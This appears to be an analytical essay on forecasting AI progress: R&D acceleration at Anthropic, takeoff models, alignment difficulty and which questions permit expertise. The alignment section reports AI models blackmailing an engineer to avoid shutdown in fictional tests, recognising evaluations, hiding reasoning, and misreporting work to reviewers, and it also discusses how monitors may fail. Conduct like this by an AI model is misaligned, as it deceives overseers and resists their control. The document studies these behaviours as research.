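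Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents an index of how much of the company's research is done by AI. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages for July 2026 and grouped them. Its model Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was from 0 to 5. In August Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, but it did none of the work fully autonomously.

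The index is easy to repeat because Claude does the grading, but if Claude misjudges its own role, the error could affect every month's figure. Staff surveys have worse problems. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey offered little evidence about overall risk, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks exactly what question Anthropic's staff were answering when they reported a fourfold gain, and how long they spent on it. These doubts are reasonable given the results of the 2025 trial.

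The most thorough outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results:

| | Pace since October 2025, compared with the earlier pace |
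|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate using models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR guessed AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Epoch AI also found faster progress on three of four general measures, and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new kind of model could speed up progress once without starting a cycle in which AI keeps improving AI.

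A change in the mix of companies can also look like acceleration. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Their combined growth rate rises as Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, even if neither company speeds up. METR's study of a single company avoids this particular problem.

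### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate. Suppose growth in training hardware used to supply 40% of progress and better software 60%. For total progress to double while hardware grows at the old rate, software must improve about 2.7 times as fast, contributing 160 units for every 60 it contributed before. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

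Software progress in turn depends on labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in software progress, so doubling or tripling software progress takes four to nine times the labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the boost to labour has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace. Cotra estimates about ten times, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

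The calculation shows that a modest-looking acceleration may require a very large change in how people work. But it is an unreliable measurement, because squaring magnifies every error. With the same 40% share for hardware, METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 implies that labour has sped up by 1.4 to 17 times, before allowing for harder ideas. The staff's figure of 12 is weak confirmation, for the reasons METR gave about such surveys.

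### Whether forecasters now get feedback

These measurements let people who disagree about automated research test their views by forecasting next year's pace. Previously, they could argue for years without either side being shown wrong. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's estimate suggests that this was too low, and both can correct their next forecast.

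If takeoff builds up over several years, forecasters will get many such corrections before the most important part, and could learn how quickly the share of automated research rises and how much progress each increase brings. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's index, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. That forecast will be easy to check within 13 months. Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains, and suggest that planners rethink longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of that research.

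Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that success on today's measured tasks will carry over to the rest of research. He compares AI research with mathematics, where AI went from failing at school competitions to solving a Millennium problem in about two years. Critics say that AI still can't ask deep questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the Millennium problem without that ability, and that AI companies need it even less than mathematicians do, since they mainly want to know whether a new training method works. AI could try a great many methods and keep the ones that work.

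A computer can check a proof quickly, but checking a training method may take weeks on thousands of chips. Some research can't be checked by computer at all. In METR's November tests, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If choosing what to work on needs similar judgement, success on well-specified tasks will overstate how close AI is to running research by itself.

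More seriously, the relationships forecasters are now learning may change once AI does most of the research. Suppose AI does its share of a project 20 times as fast as people would, and people then do the rest at their usual speed. The whole project goes 1.3 times as fast if AI does 26% of the work, 6.9 times as fast at 90%, and 20 times as fast at 100%. Most of the gain comes from automating the last 10% of the work, and nobody has any data from that range.

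Computing power could have the opposite effect. On Cotra's assumption that labour and experiments matter equally, speeding up labour tenfold makes software progress 3.2 times faster, and speeding it up a thousandfold makes it 32 times faster. If instead 24% of research time goes on experiments that can't be hurried, a tenfold speed-up in labour still makes progress 3.2 times faster, but no speed-up in labour can make it more than 4.2 times faster. The two models give similar results up to a tenfold speed-up. When labour is four times as fast, for example, progress is 2 times as fast in the first model and 2.3 times in the second. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times contains both figures, so measurements this uncertain can't show which model would describe the takeoff.

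Outsiders also have trouble using this feedback. Anthropic removed from METR's report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to take much of that on trust. Even METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to interpret some of what they saw. People inside the companies could therefore develop expertise that no one outside could confirm, and they would be reporting on their own employers.

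People also sometimes disagree about whether acceleration has happened. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress about twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. The company said in early November that it might reach this threshold imminently. Cotra, reading METR's report, thought the company already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already passed an early-warning threshold. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

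Forecasters are starting to get usable feedback on how fast AI research will go next year, though only a few companies supply it and they have done so for less than a year. Forecasters have no feedback on how fast progress would be after AI replaced the researchers. Skill at predicting next year's pace would be a reason to listen to someone on that later period, mainly because testing for it would rule out people whose models already fail.

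### Erdil and Kokotajlo

Two well-informed people can look at all this evidence and still disagree about the second question. In November, Patel (2026) hosted a discussion, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gave over 50%.

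Erdil said that he and Kokotajlo differed mainly in how far each believed in a *software-only singularity*, the idea that AI could keep making itself more efficient on roughly fixed hardware and data, through many factors of ten, and fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. In the earlier model, *r* would have to stay high enough for a long time while computing power limited research very little. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in that. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot.

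Erdil and Kokotajlo both regard the gap between their probabilities as fairly small, and neither outcome would come close to settling which of them understands takeoff better. If Erdil's figure is taken as 20% and Kokotajlo's as 50%, the explosion happening in time would favour Kokotajlo by 2.5 to 1, while its not happening would favour Erdil by 0.8 to 0.5, or 1.6 to 1.

Their expectations for 2027 are further apart. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. If Erdil is right about 2027, Kokotajlo will have been wrong about the date, but they could still disagree about *r*, because AI would not have taken over the research.

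## Alignment difficulty: evidence from experiments on present models

"Alignment difficulty" is less clearly defined than "fast takeoff" because people use it for three different questions: whether a given training method makes today's models behave better, whether that method will still work on much more capable models, and how likely the whole effort to align AI is to succeed. Experiments can answer the first question quickly. Much of the disagreement is over what those answers tell us about the other two.

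### Three questions under one name

A researcher can find out within days, sometimes hours, whether a method works on today's models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI systems proposed training methods and tested them in runs of about 30 minutes on a single chip. Public benchmarks then measured ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A researcher can also split the question into parts by changing the data, the method or the model separately and repeating the test. Stability is weaker because companies replace their models every few months.

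Feedback on much more capable models arrives only after someone has built them, and alignment methods that work now may have stopped working by then. This has already happened on a small scale. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety training once consisted almost entirely of conversations, which was enough while people mainly chatted with the models, but not once the models began to use tools and act on their own. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

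That failure harmed nobody, so the company could study it and try again. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) calls situations in which an AI could succeed in going rogue "dangerous inputs". Developers can't safely run trials in such situations, so they have to infer how a model would act there from how it acts where failure is harmless.

Whether the alignment effort as a whole succeeds will be settled at most once, and people have no agreed criteria for success. *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* describes an older survey that asked roughly 117 people working on long-term AI issues how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. To score an answer, someone would have to know how good the future could have been.

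Misalignment risk depends on effort as well as technical difficulty. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Ryan Greenblatt thinks existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with international coordination and heavy investment in safety, and calls the risk "very elastic to how much people try". So two people who agree completely about the technical problem may give very different probabilities because one expects governments and companies to try harder.

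### Picking the better of two ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of researchers' skill at predicting experiments. The study took pairs of competing ideas from published papers, such as two ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safety training, and asked 25 researchers which idea had won on more benchmarks. Five researchers judged each of five topics, one of which was alignment. About two-thirds of the researchers had published on their topic, and the group spent an average of nine minutes on each pair.

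The experts' majority vote was right on 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9%, no better than tossing a coin. The best expert on each topic scored 60%, but Wen and colleagues picked the best experts by their scores on these same pairs. If five people tossed coins for nine pairs each, the best of the five would average about 69%. The experts sided with their group's majority 75% of the time, compared with about 69% for five people tossing coins.

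The experts may still have had some skill. Someone who is right 60% of the time in the long run would do this badly on 45 pairs about one time in 12. The pairs were also harder than average, and only about nine were about alignment.

There probably were patterns to learn, so Waters and Gobet's other explanation for experts' failures, too few trials, fits the experts' poor result better. The language model GPT-4.1 was right about half the time until Wen and colleagues trained it on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs. It then got 77% right on a test set of 1,585 pairs involving newer ideas, and 64% on the 45 pairs the experts judged.

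No researcher sees 6,000 results firsthand. In one set of unpublished projects, each idea took an average of 103 hours to carry out. At that rate, it would take nearly four years of full-time work to produce the roughly 70 outcomes a forecaster may need to notice poor calibration. Reading papers is faster, but researchers seldom publish ideas that failed.

Some results also depend partly on chance. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement about experiments, ran each of 24 experiments nine times from different random starting points. It used the variation in scores to estimate the error that even a perfect forecaster would make.

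Experts may still know which results they can predict. In *SciPredict* (2026), natural scientists predicted only about 20% of experimental results correctly, but they were right on 80% of the questions they judged most predictable and 5% of those they judged least predictable. Their predictions are therefore more useful if they are also asked which questions they feel able to answer. Wen and colleagues asked AI researchers only to choose between two ideas, so their study can't show whether AI researchers know which results they can predict.

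Researchers also did not excel at designing methods that work, which is a different skill from predicting which of two methods will win. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to devise fixes for the ten failures. Their methods did worse than the best ones the AI systems found, and giving the AI systems human ideas to start from did not help. The comparison favours the AI systems somewhat, since they could improve their methods by repeated testing and only their best ones counted.

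### Predicting misalignment from training data

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on data with a narrow flaw makes it misbehave much more broadly. Developers usually detect it only by testing the trained model. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues tried to predict it before training. They wrote more than 5,000 questions about whether training a given model on a given dataset would make a given type of failure significantly more common.

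Leading AI models did little better than chance at predicting whether a given failure would appear. A simple formula did much better using four numbers: how often the failure usually appears, how strongly the data push towards it, how strongly they push towards misbehaviour of any kind, and how often the model already misbehaved. Given one case where the failure appeared and one where it did not, the formula gave the first a higher risk score 80% of the time.

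Its Brier score was 0.134. Always answering 22%, roughly the share of test cases in which the failure appeared, would have scored 0.17. When Chen and colleagues gave the same four numbers to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and let it make its own estimates, it combined this useful information badly, as Goldberg's clinicians had with theirs, and scored 0.206.

The researchers fitted the formula on 12 weaker models, and it carried over to five somewhat more capable ones. But all the training sets were small, and the researchers measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions. When they used the same signals to remove harmful training examples, it was unclear whether this helped in open-ended conversations. No human forecasters took part. People could now practise on thousands of such questions with known answers, a kind of feedback that alignment researchers have lacked.

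Researchers still disagree about what emergent misalignment shows. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence, reports that models trained on harmless data expressing unusual aesthetic or scatological preferences gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 5.9% of the time, counting only coherent answers. The figure was 4.0% in an earlier study that used deliberately bad code. The comparison is rough, but a forecaster who expected only malicious data to cause the effect would have been wrong about these datasets.

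### When alignment training carries over

After the blackmail results, Anthropic's researchers tried several kinds of training on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. Kutasov and colleagues report how often it then misbehaved in a set of fictional dilemmas:

| Training | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 3% |
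| Examples of an AI advising users about the users' own dilemmas | About 1% |

The advice examples worked best, although they were the least like the test, and they also improved the model's results in a broader audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but didn't make the model behave much better elsewhere. In another experiment, documents about Claude's intended character, combined with stories of well-behaved AI, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

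Kutasov and colleagues call several of these results surprising, including how little the near-identical examples helped. They knew the model and its training as well as anyone, so their surprise is some evidence that such results are hard to predict. The evidence is weak because they did not publish forecasts made beforehand.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about aligned or misaligned AI. The effects tended to disappear after the model learned to reason at length, and they did not extend to realistic tests. Anthropic, by contrast, found that the benefit of such documents survived later training. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

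These findings can all be true, since the models, documents and tests differed. But a forecaster can't turn the number of successes and failures into a probability, because that number depends on which experiments researchers chose to run. A method's effect also depends on the model's earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training, and the models ended up with different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents.

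Forecasting how a method will work on a future model requires judging which past experiment is most comparable, and no established theory identifies which similarities matter. Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and they have no systematic evidence on how those methods will perform as models become more capable. The fixes in the automated-research study worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, but people could still check how those models behaved.

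Estimating how likely several safeguards are to fail together is no easier. Suppose a developer uses five, each with a 20% chance of failing on a very capable system. All five fail together only 0.03% of the time if their failures are independent, but 20% of the time if a single cause defeats them all. *Returning to ARC* argues that monitoring and control methods will probably break down at some point, that nobody knows when, and that the failures seem highly correlated. Testing each safeguard separately on present models can't show which figure is closer.

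### Tests that models recognise

Quick feedback is useful only if it is accurate. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the researcher Neel Nanda recalls that Claude Sonnet 4.5 at first seemed perfectly aligned, scoring 0% on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour. But the model had become good at detecting tests. In Hogarth's terms, this is a wicked environment, because a developer who trusts such scores becomes more confident without becoming more accurate.

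Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, thinks the effect of test awareness is fairly small. In his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, he writes that after the company removed a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more aware of tests, the model ended up both less aware and less misaligned. Lindsey reports that a more recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more.

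Researchers also disagree about behaviour they can observe. Leike considers recent models much better aligned than those of early 2025. But Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* says that AI systems play down problems in their work and sometimes convince reviewers that they have done things they haven't. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) says that benchmarks can measure common failures, but that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging".

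### Leike and Hubinger

Leike is now optimistic about alignment, though early in 2025 he was nervous enough about models that lied and cheated on tests to write an internal memo, which he says "didn't age well". His main evidence is automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke misbehaviour and another judges the result. Scores on these audits improved greatly over six months in 2025, and simple changes to training brought behaviour such as blackmail close to zero.

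Leike agrees that nobody knows how to align AI whose actions people can't understand. But he thinks people may only need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research, and trustworthy enough to solve the rest. People could still check that system's work. He acknowledges that his team made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks with no clear right answer, and does not know why. One commenter objected that copies of the same AI would tend to make the same mistakes, whereas human researchers can correct one another.

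His colleague Evan Hubinger is more worried, although he too thinks most present models are fairly well aligned. In his November 2025 essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he uses a scale of difficulty that runs from trivial, through building the steam engine and the Apollo programme, to P versus NP. He expects developers to succeed if they only have to remove bad behaviour they can easily detect, which he considers no harder than building the steam engine. But he thinks alignment could well be as hard as Apollo, and that experience so far has done little to rule this out.

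Early in 2024 Hubinger had estimated the chance that each of three problems would prove catastrophic:

| Possible source of misalignment | Estimate in 2024 | View in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text | 5–10% | Now 1–5% |
| Later training that brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | Seen, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Heavy training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business | 20–25% | Hardly tested yet |

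If we take the middle of each range and treat the problems as independent, the 2024 estimates imply about a 37% chance of at least one catastrophe. Lowering only the text-prediction estimate to 3% reduces that to 34%, so nearly two years of good news had ruled out very little of what worried him.

Some critics reply that present models do provide evidence about the hard part of the problem. Many pessimists used to expect capable AI to be a ruthless optimiser, but today's models seem much more human-like. Others expect human-level AI to be a different kind of system, so they put little weight on experiments with present models, whatever the results.

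Hubinger and Leike work for the same company and know the same models, so a lack of information hardly explains their disagreement. They mostly disagree about how far results from present models extend. Heavy training on long tasks should help settle this. If it produces no power-seeking, Hubinger should be less concerned about his largest worry, and if audit scores get worse, Leike should worry more.

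How reassuring a good result is depends on how often a misaligned model would also pass the test. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is secretly misaligned, and an aligned model would pass an audit 95% of the time. If a misaligned model would pass 80% of the time, a pass lowers that chance only to about 27%. If a misaligned model would pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers it to about 8%. Hubinger therefore wants researchers to make models misaligned on purpose to measure how often their tests catch the problem.

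### What AI researchers say about alignment

Most AI researchers don't work on alignment, so their opinions of it may rest on little reading. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people, mainly academics and engineers with experience in machine learning. The table shows how many agreed with some of the statements:

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
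| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI | 43% |
| Future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own | 37% |
| We can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 35% |

Many knew little about the field's basic ideas. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name. The same was true of 58% for scalable oversight, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, and of 63% for *instrumental convergence*, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on.

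People who knew AI safety ideas such as scalable oversight were more worried about AI risk. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research.

The evidence for this is thin. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and about ten respondents were safety researchers. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of 0.23 with rejecting the view that people overstate the risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about alignment. When Field gave respondents short articles, including some that warned about advanced AI, their opinions hardly changed.

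Someone who has never heard of instrumental convergence has probably not considered one of the main arguments for expecting alignment to be hard, which is a reason to discount their opinion. But knowing the argument well doesn't show that someone can judge how likely it is to hold for future AI.

Specialists' opinions about which research is promising are also untested as forecasts. The *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security for importance and tractability, then multiplied the two ratings to rank the areas. A tractability rating could become a forecast if the organisers said in advance what progress they expected in each area, and by when.

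## Which common AI questions permit expertise: a classification

AI questions range from those where forecasters soon learn how accurate they were, such as next year's coding scores, to those where they may never find out, such as whether today's alignment methods will work on far more capable systems. Most fall in between, and a reader can classify a new question by checking the conditions for expertise in order.

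### The sorting procedure

1. Has anyone had enough independent resolved cases to learn from? If not, go to step 3.
2. Did the relation they learned last long enough to be useful? If so, go to step 4.
3. Can forecasters split the question into parts that pass steps 1 and 2, and do they know the rule for recombining the parts? With no such parts, there is no present basis for expertise. With parts but no rule, expertise is possible on the parts only. With both, continue.
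4. Has anyone beaten informed outsiders and a simple baseline? If so, someone has shown expertise. If not, expertise is possible but not yet shown.

The cases in step 1 have to resemble the question. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, so good calibration overall doesn't guarantee good calibration on a particular subject. According to *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, subject experts are often poor forecasters in their own field, and superforecasters' skill doesn't necessarily carry over to a new field.

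The number of results a forecaster needs to detect an error depends on the kind of answer. A forecaster may need about 70 yes-or-no outcomes to notice that events given a 10% chance happen 20% of the time. Forecasters can learn faster from numerical answers, because each result shows the size of the error. If someone's figures are too low by as much as their typical random error, about seven independent results will reveal the bias with the same reliability. If the bias is half that size, it takes about 25. Forecasters of revenue or benchmark scores could therefore learn from fairly few results, provided the results don't all reflect the same cause.

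Whether a relation lasts long enough to support a forecast depends on how far ahead the forecast is. The doubling time of METR's time horizon has shortened, so the long-run trend may be good enough for forecasting next year's time horizon but useless for forecasting the time horizon in 2031.

Ajeya Cotra's "Bio Anchors", an older model of when human-level AI will arrive, had checkable parts but no tested rule for recombining them. It combined the growth of computing power with estimates of how much an AI would need to be as capable as the human brain. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes how John Crox later compared the assumptions of this model and a similar one by Tom Davidson with data from 2020 to 2025. Both models had underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute. Forecasters can learn from that mistake, but they have no such data on how much computing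 power a human-level AI would need. Sarma and colleagues note that estimates of the brain's computing capacity differ by orders of magnitude.

Step 4 is included because people can predict the answers to some questions without expertise. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment by now, but anyone who assumed "no change" would have been right too.

### Twelve questions

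The table applies the procedure to common questions as things stood in December 2026.

| Class | Question | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expertise shown** | Which of two research methods will do better in a planned experiment? | Thousands of past results to learn from | A language model trained on 6,000 results picked the winner 77% of the time |
| **Possible but not yet shown** | What will the best score on a given benchmark be next year? | Many benchmarks, with results within a year | Epoch AI found most forecasts for 2025 close, but LEAP's experts badly underestimated two benchmarks |
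| | How long will the longest time horizon be next year? | Frequent measurements, but a changing pace | By March 2026, Cotra thought her January forecast for the end of the year was too low |
| | How much computing power will AI companies have next year? | Growth follows hardware costs and investment | Sarma and colleagues rate the trend as a robust signal, but two well-known models underestimated growth |
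| | How much revenue will the leading AI companies have next year? | Frequent figures, but from very few companies | Forecasters expected $16 billion for 2025, and the result was $30.4 billion |
| | Will a given AI bill become law this year? | A clear deadline, and practice on similar political questions | Superforecasters have good records on short-range politics, but Nardo finds that AI specialists' political forecasts mostly failed |
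| **On parts only** | How will AI have changed employment by 2030? | Adoption is measurable, but its effect on jobs is hard to isolate | Todd reports that AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4% |
| | When will human-level AI arrive? | Nobody knows what level of the measurable parts is enough | Lifland and colleagues doubt that any finite time horizon marks even fully automated coding |
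| | How fast will takeoff be? | The present pace of research is measurable, but the pace without human researchers is not | Two models that fit today's data equally well give very different takeoffs |
| **No present basis** | When will AI solve a particular famous open problem? | A single event that may depend on ideas nobody can list | Alexander reports a forecast of 5% for a Millennium problem in 2026, the year AI solved one |
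| | Will today's alignment methods work on far more capable AI? | Nobody can test them on such systems yet | Similar training had lasting benefits at Anthropic but not at OpenAI |
| | Will AI cause a catastrophe by 2100? | No feedback in time to learn from | The Forecasting Research Institute found no link between short-run accuracy and estimates of the risk |

Only a trained language model has shown expertise here. It got 77% of 1,585 test pairs right, where tossing a coin would get about half, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The formula that predicted which training data would cause misalignment also beat leading AI models and a constant forecast of the usual rate. Human researchers might do as well as the model if they could practise on thousands of scored cases. The placement applies only to experiments like those the model learned from, so an experiment without precedents would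 belong lower in the table.

Employment questions are hard to classify because forecasters lack a rule for the timing of AI's effects as well as their size. Sarma and colleagues cite Danish research that found AI had very little effect on the labour market up to early 2024. The effects may turn out to be small, or they may still be at an early stage, since electricity took decades to raise productivity measurably. Someone who forecasts AI adoption well has no tested way to choose between these explanations.

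Takeoff speed and the future of today's alignment methods both concern systems nobody has built, and placing them in different classes is the closest call in the table. This year's research pace is an early stage of the process that a takeoff forecast describes, and forecasters can put it into an explicit model, though the model may later fail. An alignment experiment on a present system is only a similar case, and no established model connects its result to a far more capable system. If researchers found such a connection and tested it over several generations of AI systems, the alignment question would move to a higher class.

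*The Doom Franchise* (Recht, 2026) compares warnings about AI with earlier catastrophe forecasts that failed. *The Population Bomb* predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth* supported similar fears with a computer simulation. These failures are a good reason not to trust a forecast just because it comes with charts, but they are much weaker evidence that an AI catastrophe is unlikely. Overpopulation and AI are different dangers, and if an extinction forecast had come true, no one would be alive to cite it.

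### Benchmarks: good conditions, errors in one direction

Forecasters of benchmark scores have good conditions for learning, yet most of them have underestimated progress. They do already beat the simplest baseline, which assumes that scores won't change. On the four benchmarks in the AI Digest survey for 2025 that report percentages, the median forecasts had an average error of 10 points, according to Epoch AI's figures. Assuming no change would have given an average error of 30 points, even starting from the scores OpenAI's o3 model had already reached on two of them. But that baseline is easy to beat when everyone expects scores to rise. To show expertise, forecasters would have to beat an extrapolation of the past trend, on benchmarks chosen in advance.

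Errors in one direction are somewhat encouraging because people can correct a steady bias. For example, when forecasting results on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, some AI Digest respondents didn't extend the existing trend, or wrongly expected companies to avoid reporting high scores that would attract scrutiny. Feedback could correct both mistakes. The heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. As a crude correction, Todd suggests that readers would have done well to assume that whatever these leaders expected within six months would take six to 18 months.

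No single correction works for every benchmark, though. Adding ten points to all four AI Digest forecasts would have reduced the average error only from 10.1 points to 9.8, because one forecast was already too high and another was almost exact. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted growth that was too fast on most measures but too slow on revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Someone who could tell in advance which measures would rise fastest would have real skill, but there is still little evidence that anyone can.

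Predicting a score is also easier than predicting what a company will decide about it. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in several areas. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three related questions are far too few to judge the forecasters. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no valid answer because OpenAI removed that category from its framework.

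### Dates that may be drawing near

The date of human-level AI is a long-range question only if human-level AI is far away. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher, a narrower milestone, would arrive before 2029. METR then published its report on the pace of research at Anthropic. By November, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, all thought the milestone would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. Their simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and their full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate.

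If forecasters who expect human-level AI soon are right, the trends they rely on need to last only a year or so. Fast growth in effective compute also means that a mistake about how much is needed changes the date less. If human-level AI needs 1,000 times as much effective compute as a forecaster thought, and effective compute grows fourfold a year, it arrives five years later than forecast. With tenfold growth, it arrives three years later. This assumes that more effective compute would eventually be enough, which some researchers dispute.

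But nobody can be sure that the date is near without already knowing roughly when it is. Someone who expects the milestone in 2045 can look at the same measurements as someone who expects it in 2027 and conclude that the question is still decades from resolution. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system that outperforms people in 80% of fields could be very close to human-level AI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% requires. The agreement among the extrapolations is also weaker evidence than it looks, because several rely on the same few months of data from one company.

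Asking each year whether the milestone will arrive within 12 months would provide regular but limited feedback, because the correct answer will be "no" until it arrives, which favours anyone who always says "no". For now, the date belongs under "parts only", even if the milestone is close.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about AI can affect what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about chips. Companies, investors and governments then planned around it, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". An optimistic AI forecast can similarly attract money and staff, which may speed up development. The accuracy of a forecast that comes true this way may depend on people continuing to act on it.

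Warnings can have the opposite effect, making the predicted outcome less likely. In the article that moved their dates to 2027, Lifland and colleagues also called for a pause or a substantial slowing of AI development. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress and a possible AI takeover within six to 12 months, and also called for a pause. If governments and companies heed these calls, the forecasts may prove wrong as a result.

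Suppose a respected forecaster thinks an AI disaster has a 30% chance if governments do nothing and a 10% chance if they act. Suppose also that the chance of their acting is twice whatever probability the forecaster announces. If the forecaster announces *q*, the chance of disaster becomes

2*q* × 0.1 + (1 − 2*q*) × 0.3 = 0.3 − 0.4*q*

Announcing 30% makes action likely enough to reduce the chance of disaster to 18%. Announcing 18% makes action less likely, and the chance rises to about 23%. The only announced probability *q* that remains correct after publication is the solution to *q* = 0.3 − 0.4*q*, about 21%. To find it, the forecaster must know how governments respond to forecasts, which requires political rather than technical skill.

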